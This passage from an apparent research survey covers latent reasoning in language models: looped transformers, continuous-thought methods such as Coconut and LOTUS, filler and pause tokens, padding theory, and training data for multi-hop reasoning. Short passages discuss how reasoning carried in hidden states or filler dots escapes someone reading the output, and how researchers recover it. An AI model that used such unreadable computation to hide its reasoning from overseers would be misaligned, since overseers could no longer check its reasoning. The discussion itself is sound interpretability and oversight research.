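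On MMLU, the smaller Ouro model scored about 66% with an average of 2.5 loops, compared with 67% when it always used four. Without the second stage of training, it scored about 64% with the same number of loops. A much simpler rule, stopping once the hidden state barely changes from one loop to the next, came within one or two points of the fully trained gate, so most of the saving doesn't depend on an elaborate gate.

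### Ouro's training and results

Zhu and colleagues started Ouro with 24 layers and eight loops. Training became unstable, with sudden jumps in the error, so after three trillion tokens they cut the number of loops to four. They then split the model into two versions. One kept the 24 layers and has 1.4 billion parameters. The other started with two copies of each layer, giving it 48 layers and 2.6 billion parameters. With four loops, the two versions apply 96 and 192 layers in sequence, respectively.

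Both versions trained on another three trillion tokens of mostly web text, 1.4 trillion of higher-quality text, 20 billion of long documents and 300 billion that included many questions with worked solutions. This brought the total to 7.7 trillion tokens. The table compares them with larger Qwen3 models, using versions of both families from before their final training as reasoning models. BBH is a collection of difficult reasoning tasks.

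| Model | Training tokens | MMLU | BBH | GSM8K | MATH-500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro 1.4B, four loops | 7.7 trillion | 67.4 | 71.0 | 78.9 | 82.4 |
| Qwen3 4B | 36 trillion | 73.2 | 71.0 | 72.9 | 59.6 |
| Ouro 2.6B, four loops | 7.7 trillion | 74.6 | 80.5 | 81.6 | 90.9 |
| Qwen3 8B | 36 trillion | 76.6 | 77.7 | 83.1 | 62.3 |

Ouro does well for its number of parameters, but with four loops the smaller model uses about as much computation per token as an ordinary model with 5 billion parameters. The comparison also can't separate the effect of looping from that of the training data. Much of Ouro's large lead on MATH-500 may come from the worked solutions in its last stage of training.

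Looping also didn't remove the need for a written chain of thought. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned both models on 8.3 million examples to produce Ouro-Thinking, which writes a chain of thought and loops on each token of it. On AIME 2024, the 1.4B version solved 65% of the problems, compared with 61% for Qwen3 4B. The 2.6B version also solved 65%, fewer than Qwen3 8B's 73%. Reinforcement learning didn't improve the results further. One obstacle was that fast text-generation software is designed for models in which every token takes the same path. A version that always used four loops avoided this problem but still didn't improve.

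To save memory, Zhu and colleagues tried storing keys and values from only the last of the four loops. This failed for the prompt but worked for tokens the model generates, with almost no loss on GSM8K and a loss of two points on MATH-500. Storing only the last loop also lets information pass from the top of the model back to the bottom without going through the text, because the first loop at each new token now reads states from the last loop at earlier tokens. The longest chain of unreadable steps then grows with the length of the output, as in a recurrent network.

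Each loop produces a prediction that people can read. Zhu and colleagues take the changes between these predictions as evidence that the loops do real reasoning rather than just justify an answer the model has already chosen. They asked Ouro whether pairs of questions meant the same thing, and its answers after the second and fourth loops matched in only 361 of 1,000 cases. The later loops clearly changed many answers, but 36% agreement is below the roughly 50% expected from coin tosses on a yes-or-no question. The second loop may have leaned towards one answer, and the predictions don't show why the model changed its answers.

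### Whether looping adds knowledge

Zhu and colleagues also ran controlled experiments on small models to find out whether looping helps a model store facts or use them. To test storage, they invented biographies of 20,000 to 500,000 people, each with a gender, birth date, university, subject and employer. They trained models of 1 to 40 million parameters on them, showing each biography 1,000 times. The models stored about 2 bits per parameter whether they used one loop or four, so looping did not increase how much they could store.

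In a test of how well models use knowledge, the models evaluated nested arithmetic expressions modulo 23 (keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23). They had to answer immediately. They needed to know the results of single operations and combine up to 24 of them in the right order.

| Layers × loops | Accuracy, 10 operations | 16 operations | 24 operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 1 | 21.5% | 8.4% | 7.5% |
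| 2 × 6 | 98.1% | 96.3% | 78.0% |
| 3 × 1 | 75.4% | 29.8% | 11.0% |
| 3 × 4 | 97.9% | 95.8% | 92.2% |
| 6 × 1 | 84.7% | 59.5% | 20.0% |
| 6 × 2 | 93.4% | 88.5% | 35.1% |
| 12 × 1 | 93.6% | 94.4% | 34.8% |

More loops always helped when the weights were held fixed. A model with three layers run four times and a model with 12 separate layers both apply 12 layers in sequence, but on the longest expressions the looped model scored 92% and the ordinary one 35%. The ordinary model had enough depth to do everything the looped one does, since its 12 layers could contain four copies of the same three, but training didn't find that solution. Repeating the layers evidently makes a repeated procedure easier to learn.

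The same was true of three-hop questions about invented people, such as who taught the instructor of someone's teacher. With more loops, a six-layer model learned to answer new questions from fewer examples. This fits Zhang and colleagues' finding that sharing weights between lower and upper layers helps with the second hop.

### What one repetition is worth

Schwethelm, Rückert and Kaissis (2026), in *How Much Is One Recurrence Worth?*, measured how much performance a model loses when it repeats layers instead of giving each its own weights. Every model in their main experiment applied 20 layers in sequence, with two in the prelude, 16 in the middle and two in the coda. The middle consisted of 16 separate layers, eight run twice, four run four times or two run eight times. Models of the same width therefore used almost the same compute per token, but the most heavily looped ones had less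 than a third as many weights as those without loops.

They trained 116 models on educational web text with six different compute budgets, and fitted one formula to the error in predicting new text:

L = E + A(N₁ + r^φ N₂)^−α + B D^−β

Here N₁ is the number of weights the model uses once per token, N₂ the number in the repeated block, r the number of loops and D the number of training tokens. E, A, B, α and β are constants fitted to the data. The exponent φ measures how much the repetitions help. Running a block four times would be as good as having four separate blocks if φ were 1, and would be no better than running it once if φ were 0.

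The best fit was φ = 0.46, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.41 to 0.53. At that value, running a block four times is worth 4^0.46, or 1.9 separate blocks. Schwethelm and colleagues summarise this as roughly half a block per run, but that average includes the first run, which counts as a full block anyway. The three repetitions add only 0.9 of a block in total, or about 0.3 each. By the same formula, a single repetition adds 0.38 of a block, and seven repetitions add an average of 0.23 each.

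A 410-million-parameter model with four loops predicted text as well as an ordinary model with 580 million parameters, but took as much compute to train as an ordinary model with a billion. The looped model's disadvantage persisted in a pair of models trained with about 20 times the largest amount of compute used in the main experiment.

The exponent φ also depends on how the model is built and trained. Adjusting the weights using only the later loops, as Geiping and colleagues did, lowered φ to 0.38. Each repetition helped less, but prediction improved overall because training took less compute per token and could therefore use more tokens. Carrying two parallel copies of the hidden state between loops and mixing them raised φ to 0.65.

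This experiment keeps depth fixed, so it measures what a model loses by sharing weights but not what it gains from extra steps. Prediction error on ordinary text also depends heavily on knowledge, which looping doesn't help a model store. The evidence on reasoning is inconclusive. On mathematical word problems and simple reasoning tasks, Schwethelm and colleagues found no consistent difference between looped and ordinary models beyond the variation between training runs. Their models may have been too small, or trained on too little mathematics, to show one.

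### When more loops make answers worse

Zhu and colleagues ran Ouro with up to eight loops to test whether each loop refines the answer further. If it did, a user could give a model more loops for harder questions.

| Loops | MMLU, 1.4B | OlympiadBench, 1.4B Thinking | OlympiadBench, 2.6B Thinking | AIME 2024, 2.6B Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41.2 | 2.2 | 19.0 | 3.0 |
| 2 | 60.4 | 59.7 | 68.6 | 52.0 |
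| 3 | 66.7 | 70.7 | 75.6 | 70.3 |
| 4 | 67.4 | 71.6 | 76.4 | 64.7 |
| 5 | 66.6 | 72.3 | 71.9 | 57.0 |
| 6 | 65.8 | 69.5 | 69.2 | 56.3 |
| 8 | 64.5 | 66.8 | 39.3 | 39.0 |

Accuracy peaked at three to five loops, close to the four used for most of the training. It then fell slowly on MMLU, where the model only chooses among given answers, and sharply for the larger Thinking model, which writes long solutions and can make a mistake at any token. The very low scores at one loop probably make looping look more valuable than it is, as tends to happen when a model is stopped early.

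In *Stabilizing Recurrent Dynamics for Test-Time Scalable Latent Reasoning in Looped Language Models*, Yang, Han and colleagues (2026) investigated the cause with very small models that learned to add four-digit numbers by running a single layer four times. The type of failure depended on where the layer applied normalisation. When it normalised only its internal inputs or outputs, each loop added to the hidden state without limit, and the state eventually drifted into a range where the layer no longer worked. When it normalised the whole state at the end, the state stayed within bounds but settled on values that gave wrong answers. Adding layers before and after the loop solved neither problem. Varying the number of loops during training helped considerably with the first problem, but the state still drifted.

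They then added a penalty based on how much one loop amplifies a small change in the hidden state. If the amplification is below one, differences shrink with every loop and the state settles. With this penalty and a random number of loops during training, the addition model stayed at 100% accuracy however many loops it ran.

The new method only partly prevented Ouro's accuracy from falling with extra loops. After fine-tuning with it, the 1.4B model scored 82% on GSM8K with four loops and 74% with eight. Over the same increase in loops, the original model fell from 75% to 58%, and a version with ordinary fine-tuning fell from 80% to 60%. Accuracy fell with the new method even though eight loops was within the range of one to 16 that Yang and colleagues sampled during fine-tuning. The original Ouro had also been trained with eight loops for its first three trillion tokens, apparently without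 lasting benefit.

Fein-Ashley and Rashidinejad designed Attractor Models, in which an ordinary transformer produces an initial output and a smaller looped part refines it until it almost stops changing, so the number of loops isn't fixed in advance. Training adjusts the weights using only the settled state, so memory use doesn't grow with the number of loops. They report that an Attractor Model with 770 million parameters outperformed an ordinary transformer with 1.3 billion that was trained on twice as many tokens.

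During training, the first proposal moved so close to the settled state that the looped part could be removed afterwards with little loss. At least in those cases, looping mainly served to train the ordinary layers, and the finished model needed few of the extra serial steps.

### Feeding the hidden state back

The second approach adds steps along the sequence, as a written chain does. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) calls its version Coconut, short for chain of continuous thought. The model reads the question and then switches to a latent mode, where it uses the final hidden state at the last position directly as the next input. After a set number of these continuous thoughts, it switches back and writes its answer.

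Each thought takes a full pass through the layers. A 32-layer model that generates six thoughts before its first output token can apply 7 × 32 = 224 layers in sequence, counting the pass that produces the token. It also doesn't have to fit each intermediate result into a token.

A model must be trained to use its own hidden states as input, so Coconut starts with written chains of reasoning and gradually removes their steps during training. The chain for the earlier example, 17 × 24, has three written steps: 17 × 20 = 340, 17 × 4 = 68 and 340 + 68 = 408.

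1. The model trains on the question, all three steps and the answer.
2. One continuous thought replaces the first step. The model trains to predict the other two steps and the answer.
3. A second thought replaces the second step, and the model trains on what remains.
4. A third thought replaces the last step, leaving only the question, three thoughts and the answer.

Hao and colleagues can also replace each removed step with several thoughts. Training rewards a thought for helping to predict the text that follows, not for encoding the step it replaced, so the first thought needn't contain 340. Training is slow because the model must finish each thought before starting the next.

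Later methods tie the continuous thoughts more closely to written reasoning steps. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, in which a model using continuous thoughts learns to produce the right answer and to match certain hidden states of a model that writes out its chain of thought. During training, SIM-CoT adds a second model that is trained to reconstruct each written step from the corresponding continuous thought.

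These methods worked well on small models but fell behind as models grew. Fan, Svete and Lee (2026) compared them with their own method, LOTUS, on GSM8K in *Bridging the Gap Between Latent and Explicit Reasoning with Looped Transformers*.

| Model | No chain | Written chain | CODI | CODI with SIM-CoT | LOTUS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 124 million parameters | 19.1% | 42.7% | 42.0% | 42.6% | 44.1% |
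| Llama 3.2 1B | 28.8% | 58.4% | 52.7% | 56.1% | 57.3% |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 38.3% | 71.5% | 60.8% | 62.3% | 70.0% |

CODI with SIM-CoT fell further behind a written chain of thought, from 0.1 points to 2.3 and then 9.2. Fan and colleagues suspect that the thoughts drift away from useful computation when they aren't tied directly to written steps.

### LOTUS and its use of written chains

LOTUS combines looping with extra positions. It places 150 blank positions between the question and the answer, in six groups of 25, with each group standing for one step of the solution. It then runs the whole model over these positions repeatedly:

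hₜ = f(E + hₜ₋₁)

Here f is the full model, which can also attend to the question; E is the set of learned starting vectors for the blank positions; and hₜ represents their hidden states after loop t. After six loops, the model generates its answer from the final hidden states. Each loop processes all 150 positions in parallel, so the number of passes depends on the number of loops, not the length of the chain.

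Training uses the model's error in predicting the answer and its error in predicting a written chain from the blank positions. The first blank position should predict the first token of the chain's first step, the second position the second token, and so on. LOTUS learned from 385,000 school mathematics problems with chains written as short formulas.

With the 3B model, LOTUS scored within 1.5 points of a written chain. Its thinking phase was 2.5 times faster, taking 133 milliseconds per problem compared with 339 for the written chain, and the whole answer took 181 milliseconds compared with 384. When the training chains were full sentences, LOTUS scored 68.1% and a written chain 68.4%, and the thinking phase was 6.9 times faster. The speed-up was larger mostly because full sentences take many more tokens to write, while LOTUS still runs six loops. Fan and colleagues measured these times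 with one question at a time. A server that already fills its hardware with parallel work would probably gain less.

LOTUS also scored higher than a written chain on average across three other sets of mathematics problems (63.9% against 62.1%), as did CODI with SIM-CoT (62.8%). The written chain was still slightly ahead on the hardest set.

LOTUS depends heavily but not entirely on written chains. When trained only on the answers, it scored 63.3%, compared with 38.3% for a model with no chain. The loops, the extra positions and the answers therefore account for 25 of the 33 points that a written chain adds, and training on the written steps accounts for most of the rest. Even the version trained only on answers started from a Llama model already trained on a great deal of human text, which presumably includes worked solutions.

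The written steps also shape what the hidden states contain. When Fan and colleagues applied the model's normal output step to the blank positions, the correct token of the written chain ranked first 71% of the time, compared with 9% for the version trained only on answers. LOTUS therefore produces something close to a draft of the written chain, all at once. The draft also gives some weight to numbers from other valid solutions, so LOTUS isn't just reproducing memorised ones. Among numbers that appeared only in an alternative solution, 64% ranked in the top five at some position.

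This readability is useful for oversight. However, the model computes its answer from the hidden states, not from the tokens that a reader extracts, so the hidden states may contain reasoning that the extracted text leaves out.

The effect of the number of loops is harder to interpret. Fan and colleagues trained separate models with two to six loops, and ran the six-loop model with fewer or more than six.

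| Loops | Trained with this number | Trained with six |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 14.6% | 40.0% |
| 3 | 23.2% | 55.0% |
| 4 | 52.6% | 63.5% |
| 5 | 68.1% | 68.7% |
| 6 | 70.0% | 70.0% |
| 7 | not tested | 69.3% |

A model trained with six loops and cut to two solved 40% of the problems, while one trained with two loops solved only 14.6%. Two loops are therefore enough for 40% of the problems, and the lower score reflects a failure to learn rather than a limit on how many steps fit. The first column therefore does not establish that these problems need at least five loops.

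Fan and colleagues chose six groups because 99% of the solutions in GSM8K have at most six steps, and LOTUS has to write out the rest of any longer solution. They tested it only on mathematics and on models of up to 3 billion parameters. Training it also requires solutions whose steps a person or another model has already written out. So far, LOTUS speeds up reasoning that a model could already learn to write, and nobody has shown that it can solve problems for which no written steps exist.

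## Filler and pause tokens

LOTUS runs its blank positions through the model six times. Without this looping, blank positions let a model do more computation in parallel, but they don't add sequential steps. The simplest kind is a filler token, which has no useful content, such as a dot placed between the question and the answer. A pause token serves the same purpose, but developers add it to the vocabulary and train the model to use it.

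### One dot before the answer

The diagram shows one route through a dot in a three-layer model.

```
           end of question          dot           answer position

layer 3           o                  o         ┌──►  o ──► answer

│
layer 2           o         ┌──►     o ────────┘     o
                            │
layer 1           o ────────┘        o               o
```

Information goes up a layer whenever it moves to a later position, so the route through the dot is three layers long, the same as the direct route from the question. The model predicts a next token at the dot, but the software ignores the prediction because the next token is already fixed, so nothing the top layer computes there returns to layer 1. In a 32-layer model, adding 100 dots leaves the longest chain of computation at 32 layers, whereas each token the model writes could add another 32.

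The dots let the model do more work in parallel. To add the atomic numbers of tungsten and carbon, a model could look up 74 at one dot and 6 at another, then add them in a higher layer. Each dot can attend to the whole question, which the question's early tokens can't do. But the dots are identical, so the model has to use their positions to assign them different work, as *Filler tokens don't allow sequential reasoning* points out. Dots are also faster than written steps, because the model can process them all at once.

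According to one reply to that essay, extra parallel work could still help with sequential problems. If a model can finish a step in fewer layers by spreading it over several positions, it can fit more steps into the same forward pass.

### Training a model to use dots

In *Let's Think Dot by Dot*, Pfau, Merrill and Bowman (2024) designed a task to suit this kind of parallel work. In 3SUM, the model reads a list such as A = 05, B = 75, C = 22 and D = 13, and decides whether there are three items whose digits add up to a multiple of 10 in every position. Here B, C and D qualify, because 7 + 2 + 1 and 5 + 2 + 3 both equal 10. There are many triples, but the model can check each one independently. At each dot, it can add one pair in one layer and look for a matching third item in the next. At the answer position, it then only has to check whether it found a match at any dot.

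In the second task, 2SUM-Transform, the model counts the pairs that add up to zero. The digits are all shifted, and only the last input token identifies the shifts, so the model can't start matching pairs until it reaches that token.

Pfau and colleagues trained a four-layer model with 34 million parameters on each task. The 3SUM results are for lists of 12 three-digit items, and the 2SUM results are the best of five runs.

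| Task | Immediate answer | Dots | Written chain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3SUM | 66% | 100% | 100% |
| 2SUM-Transform | 78.7% | 93.6% | 95.1% |

The 66% score is close to what guessing would achieve, even though the immediate-answer models made five times as many passes through the training data. With lists of only six items, the model learned 3SUM without dots, so the dots help only when the task is large enough.

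The model needed specific training data to learn to use the dots. Half of the 3SUM training sequences contained dots, and the other half contained the written-out sum of every pair. When Pfau and colleagues trained a model only on sequences with dots, using lists of 14 items, accuracy stayed at about 71%, no better than answering immediately.

They also tried pairing the dots with more human-like chains of thought, which checked one digit of a triple and went on to the next only if the first added up to zero. The models failed to transfer this to dots in eight of nine runs. In the ninth, accuracy was still 93% with a tenth of the dots, so that model hardly needed them. The lists of pair sums probably work because they train the model to do an independent calculation at each position, which it can still do when the text there is a dot. In a human-like chain, later calculations depend on earlier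 results, and dots can't carry those results back to the first layer.

### What padding adds in theory

Theorists call added blank tokens padding. *Exact Expressive Power of Transformers with Padding* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2025) proved that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and polynomially many blank tokens can solve exactly the problems in TC0. Earlier work had shown only that such a transformer can't solve problems outside TC0.

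The construction resembles the 3SUM solution. With nᵏ blank tokens, each token can represent one way of choosing k positions in an input of length n. The model evaluates a condition for all the choices at once, then uses attention to count how many satisfy it. Padding adds no depth, so it can't remove the depth limit that He and colleagues' Necessity theorem relies on.

A padded transformer can gain the depth it lacks by looping, which means repeating a block of layers. If it repeats the block about (log n)ᵈ times on an input of length n, where d is at least 1, it can solve exactly the problems in TCᵈ, the class that allows majority-gate circuits whose depth grows as (log n)ᵈ. With d = 1, this includes finding paths in graphs. Together, the classes for all values of d make up NC, the class of problems that can be solved efficiently in parallel. Merrill and Sabharwal therefore present padding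 with looping as a faster but less powerful alternative to a chain of thought.

Their proof uses an idealised form of attention. In *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*, Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) found that the results also hold for the softmax attention used in real models, provided the weights can be adjusted to the input length, and that widening the model adds no further power once each position has enough bits to identify it. Numerical precision does matter, because with a fixed number of bits per value, padded transformers are limited to AC0, or to its deeper counterparts if they loop.

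It is still partly an open question whether these gains require padding. London and Kanade (2025), in *Pause Tokens Strictly Increase the Expressivity of Constant-Depth Transformers*, proved that they do when precision is fixed and each input length can have its own unrelated set of weights. They couldn't prove it for precision that grows with log n, because that would require limits on TC0 circuits that nobody has proved. The constructions also use impractical amounts of padding, such as the n³ blank tokens in Merrill and Sabharwal's path-finding construction.

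London and Kanade's own experiment shows that learning can fall short of these theorems. Two-layer transformers trained on parity never did better than chance when the final answer was the only training signal. With extra labels on the pause tokens, indicating whether the input contained at least one 1, at least two, and so on, they stayed accurate on much longer inputs than a model without pauses, whose accuracy had fallen to chance by 100 bits. The model without pauses had different labels, so the pauses may not explain the whole difference. Four-layer transformers trained by He and colleagues usually learned parity without padding.

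### Pause tokens during pretraining

Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023), in *Think before you speak*, tested whether a model could learn to use blank positions from ordinary text. They pretrained models of 130 million and 1 billion parameters on 200 billion tokens of web text, with pause tokens inserted at random to make up 10% of the sequence. They did not train the models to predict the pauses. They then fine-tuned the models on nine tasks, placing 10 or 50 pauses before each answer. The table compares the 1B models with one that never used pauses.

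| Pauses in pretraining | Pauses in fine-tuning and use | Result |
|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | better on eight of nine tasks |
| no | yes | smaller gains on about five tasks, worse on GSM8K |
| yes | no | clear gains on two tasks |

With pauses throughout, accuracy rose by 18 points on SQuAD, where the model finds an answer in a passage, and by 8 points on a common-sense test, but only from 7.5% to 8.5% on GSM8K, a set of mathematics problems. These gains fit the idea that pauses help with parallel work, since searching a passage needs less sequential reasoning than solving a mathematics problem. The gains may be slightly inflated, because Goyal and colleagues reported the better of two pause counts for each task. But they also tuned the training settings for the ordinary model and pretrained the pause model on 10% less real text, which may have reduced the gains.

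On GSM8K, the benefit of pause tokens disappeared when their number rose from 10 to 50. The smaller model improved on only six tasks, and Goyal and colleagues suggest that it may have lacked the capacity to do enough different calculations at the extra positions.

*Towards Understanding Pause Token Fine-Tuning Dynamics* (2026) describes fine-tuning with a pause token after each step of a worked solution or each line of code. This adds about 16 pauses to a mathematics example (2.2% of the tokens) and 27 to a code example (9.8%). The pauses can add parallel computation between steps, while the written text still carries results from one step to the next.

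*Thinking Without Words* (2026) trains models to reason with abstract tokens that have no meaning in human language. Unlike filler dots, these tokens can add serial steps, as written words do, if the model chooses each one.

### Gains without special training

Goyal and colleagues found that adding dots to an ordinarily trained model didn't help, and Pfau and colleagues cite tests from 2023 in which Claude 2 and GPT-3.5 didn't benefit either. Some later models do benefit, without any known training on filler. In *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Greenblatt (2025) made models answer mathematics problems immediately, with or without a sequence of numbers after the problem. Adding a count to 300 raised Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy on 907 fairly easy competition problems from 45% to 51%. Repeating the problem five times had the same effect.

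The effect varied by model and task. Filler raised Gemini 3 Pro's accuracy from 46% to 53% on the competition problems but lowered it from 53% to 32% on generated arithmetic. GPT-4.1's accuracy did not change significantly on either set.

Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026), in *Reading Between the Dots*, found larger gains in two open models, DeepSeek V3 and Kimi K2.

| Task | DeepSeek V3, without and with filler | Kimi K2, without and with filler |
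|---|---|---|
| Recall one number and add another | 54%, 72% | not reported |
| Recall two numbers and add them | 21%, 24% | 27%, 36% |
| Recall a name and give one of its letters | 61%, 70% | 69%, 75% |
| Solve a short system of equations | 31%, 61% | 18%, 36% |

The improvement on equations is the most surprising result because solving them takes sequential steps. Given ab = 51 and da = 2ab − 21, a model asked for 3da − 79 has to compute 102, 81 and 243 before it reaches 164. DeepSeek V3 solved 31% of these problems without filler, so the steps can fit within its layers. With filler, the logit lens showed the same intermediate values appearing in the same order through the layers, but spread across the dots. Filler therefore seems to make the model more reliable on sequences that already fit within its layers, without allowing longer ones. The experiments don't show whether each step takes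 fewer layers or the model benefits from several parallel attempts.

Kimi K2.5, a reasoning model from January 2026 tested with its written reasoning suppressed, also improved on the equations, from 31% to 46%. In a separate test, it was told to write the filler itself and did so in 71% of attempts. In those attempts, 25 dots raised its accuracy from 29% to 39%.

This matters for oversight because dots reveal nothing to someone reading the output. Brauer and colleagues still recovered much of the computation from the hidden states. They used the logit lens to list the 50 tokens that stood out most across the dots, then asked Claude Sonnet 4.6 what the model had been computing. Its top two guesses included the correct intermediate values in 82% to 94% of cases. But they chose tasks whose intermediate values are easy to name, counted only questions the model had answered correctly, and did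 not test a model trained to hide its reasoning.

### Telling extra computation from a changed prompt

Filler also changes the prompt, which could improve answers for reasons unrelated to the extra computation. One reader suggested in a comment on Sachan's *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens* (2023) that strange input might make a mixture-of-experts model send a question to experts better suited to hard problems. The instructions might also signal that accuracy matters. Greenblatt tested the second possibility by varying the description of the filler in Opus 4.5's prompt.

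| What the prompt said about filler | Filler present | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | no | 45.2% |
| it gives extra space to process the problem | no | 45.8% |
| it gives extra space to process the problem | yes | 51.1% |
| nothing | yes | 50.4% |
| it is a distraction | yes | 51.1% |

The gain depended on the tokens, not on the description. It could still be an effect of strange input, and moving the filler in front of the question can test for this. The prompt then contains the same odd tokens, but the model can't use them to work on the question because tokens can't attend to later ones. Brauer and colleagues found no gain from filler in that position.

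Dots, counting and the alphabet helped DeepSeek V3 about equally as filler, as expected if the benefit comes mainly from the extra positions. Scrambled numbers and letters helped less, so the filler's content also has some effect.

Filler can also disrupt the format of an answer. *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought* (2026) tested 17 kinds of filler on Qwen3.5-397B. When the prompt included ten examples of four-digit multiplication, most kinds sharply reduced accuracy, and repeating the word "pause" lowered it by 79 points. When the filler was animal names, the model stopped using the short answer format in the examples. A change in accuracy in either direction could therefore come from how the model presents its answer, so researchers need to check the format separately.

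The most direct test is to change what the model has stored at the dots without changing the text. Brauer and colleagues took pairs of questions that added the same number to different facts, and copied the keys and values at the dots from the model's run on the first question into its run on the second. With 100 dots, the answer to the first question rose from about 96th to 11th among the model's candidates for the second, and the model gave that answer 13% of the time. A general change in how the model reads the prompt wouldn't favour that answer.

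In the task with two recalled numbers, copying only the 12 positions where the first number was most often readable produced 93% of the effect of copying all 53. The other 41 had little effect.

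## Training data for reasoning without written steps

Pfau and colleagues' small models learned to use dots only when trained on a particular mix of examples. Combining facts in one forward pass also depends on the training data. A model may have enough layers for several lookups and store every fact it needs, but still fail because its training never required it to connect them. To find out what the data must contain, researchers mostly train models on invented worlds, so they know exactly which facts and questions the training data contains.

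### How the data grows with each hop

Yao, Du and colleagues (2025), in *Language models can learn implicit multi-hop reasoning*, invented a world of 500 people and 20 relations, such as "teacher" and "instructor". They divided the people into five groups of 100. For each relation, each person had one fact linking them to a random person in the next group.

They then trained the smallest GPT-2, which has 12 layers, from scratch. The training text contained a profile of every person, listing all their facts. It also contained questions such as "Who is the teacher of the instructor of Jennifer?" with the answer but no intermediate steps. All the questions started from people in the lowest group. The test consisted of new questions, which the model had to answer immediately.

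With two hops there are 100 × 20 × 20 = 40,000 possible questions, and training on half of them was enough. Yao and colleagues called those 20,000 questions a budget of ×1. For longer chains they raised the budget until accuracy passed 80%.

| Hops | Possible questions | Budget needed | Training questions | Accuracy | Accuracy at the next smaller budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 40,000 | ×1 | 20,000 | 99.9% | not tested |
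| 3 | 800,000 | ×10 | 200,000 | 94.6% | 4.9% (×5) |
| 4 | 16,000,000 | ×100 | 2,000,000 | 100% | 6.3% (×50) |

Random guessing would score 1%, so a model with half the data it needed had learned almost nothing. In a smaller world of 250 people and 10 relations, the three chain lengths required data budgets of ×1, ×5 and ×20. Yao and colleagues describe the growth as exponential. They tested only three chain lengths and a coarse set of budgets, which isn't enough to establish the exact curve, especially since two hops might have needed fewer than 20,000 questions. In both worlds, though, each extra hop multiplied the required data by roughly half the number of relations.

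A longer chain contains more facts and allows more combinations of relations. To find out which matters, Yao and colleagues limited the relations that could appear in the first two hops of four-hop questions. With only one relation allowed at each of those hops, there were 400 combinations instead of 160,000, and the ×1 data budget was enough. The required budget rose quickly as they allowed more relations. They conclude that longer chains need more training data because they allow more combinations of relations.

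The test doesn't completely separate the two causes. If the first two relations never change, each starting person always leads to the same person two hops later. The model could learn that link directly and skip a lookup.

Larger models didn't need less data. Versions of GPT-2 with up to 770 million parameters still needed data budgets of ×5 for three hops and ×20 for four in the smaller world. In the larger world, the budgets stayed at ×10 and ×100 even when training started from a GPT-2 pretrained on ordinary text. These were single runs, and even the largest model is tiny by current standards.

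The perfect scores also cover only new combinations of facts that the model had already seen combined with other facts. In the two-hop training set, each fact that a test question could use had appeared in about ten composed questions on average.

### One lookup after another

Yao and colleagues examined how the four-hop model found its answers. Probes could read all the intermediate people from the hidden state at the last token of the question, just before the answer. The researchers then replaced that hidden state with one from a question that differed in a single intermediate person. Changing the first person mattered mostly in layer 1, changing the second mattered in layers 2 and 3, and changing later people mattered in deeper layers, so the model had learned to follow the chain in order.

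If each lookup needs its own layers, a shallow model should fail on long chains even with enough data. The next table shows accuracy in the smaller world for models with two to five layers, using training budgets that were enough for a 12-layer model.

| Hops | 2 layers | 3 layers | 4 layers | 5 layers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31% | 96% | 97% | 100% |
| 3 | 13% | 55% | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 25% | 38% | 83% | 95% |

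These models needed roughly one layer per hop, sometimes with one to spare. Their steps were much closer together than in Claude Opus 4.5, where one step of a calculation took about 8% of the layers. A small model trained only on these questions can apparently use every layer for them.

Yao and colleagues also prove a lower bound on the number of layers L needed for k hops:

L ≥ k ÷ (8pdH)

Here p is the number of bits in each value, d is the width of the model and H is the number of attention heads in each layer. The proof relies on the relations coming before the person's name in the question. The model processes "the teacher of the instructor of" before it has the name, and attention must then carry a summary of the relations to the last four tokens. Each head in each layer can deliver one vector of d numbers to each of those tokens, so the summary holds at most 4LpdH bits. The researchers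 construct two relations whose chains of length k have at least 1.5ᵏ different overall effects. Distinguishing these effects takes more than k/2 bits, which gives the bound.

This argument assumes that the attention weights don't depend on the starting person, although they may depend on the relations. Yao and colleagues think this is reasonable because they see no obvious way that depending on the starting person would help, but they haven't proved the bound without the assumption. The bound also applies only to the worst set of relations, and only if the world contains at least two more entities than the chain has hops.

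The bound is extremely weak for real models. GPT-2's smallest version has a width of 768 and 12 heads, so with 16-bit values 8pdH is about 1.18 million, and the bound requires a second layer only for chains of more than a million hops. The evidence for one layer per hop therefore comes from the experiments. The bound also doesn't conflict with Merrill and Sabharwal's proof that a logarithmic number of layers can track five shuffled objects, because that proof keeps the number of objects fixed while the chain grows.

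### Easier questions first

A realistic training set would contain easy questions as well as hard ones. Yao and colleagues tested two ways of training on both. In mixed learning, the model saw two-, three- and four-hop questions together throughout training. In curriculum learning, training started with two-hop questions, then added three-hop questions and finally four-hop questions. Both methods used the same easier questions and the same total number of training steps.

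In the larger world, the mixture still needed a ×100 budget for four hops, while the curriculum needed only ×5. The ×5 counts only the four-hop questions, so it overstates the saving. The curriculum also used 32,000 two-hop and 100,000 three-hop questions, for a total of 232,000, which is about a ninth of the 2 million the model needed without help.

The order of training seems to matter because a model can build each lookup on the previous one. Without a curriculum, the layers responsible for the first three intermediate people all began to work around step 17,000. With a curriculum, the first lookup appeared during the first stage, and later stages added the others in deeper layers. Longer chains still needed more training data with a curriculum, with a data budget of ×2 for three hops and ×5 for four.

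### Memorising first, combining later

A model can also answer its two-hop training questions by memorising every answer. In *Grokked Transformers are Implicit Reasoners*, Wang, Yue and colleagues (2024) studied when a model learns to combine facts instead. They trained an eight-layer transformer on 40,000 facts about 2,000 entities, along with 7.2 two-hop examples for each fact they allowed in such examples.

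After about 14,000 training steps, the model got more than 99% of its training examples right, but at most 9.2% of new two-hop questions. Accuracy on the new questions approached 100% only after roughly 50 times as many steps. Researchers call this delayed improvement grokking.

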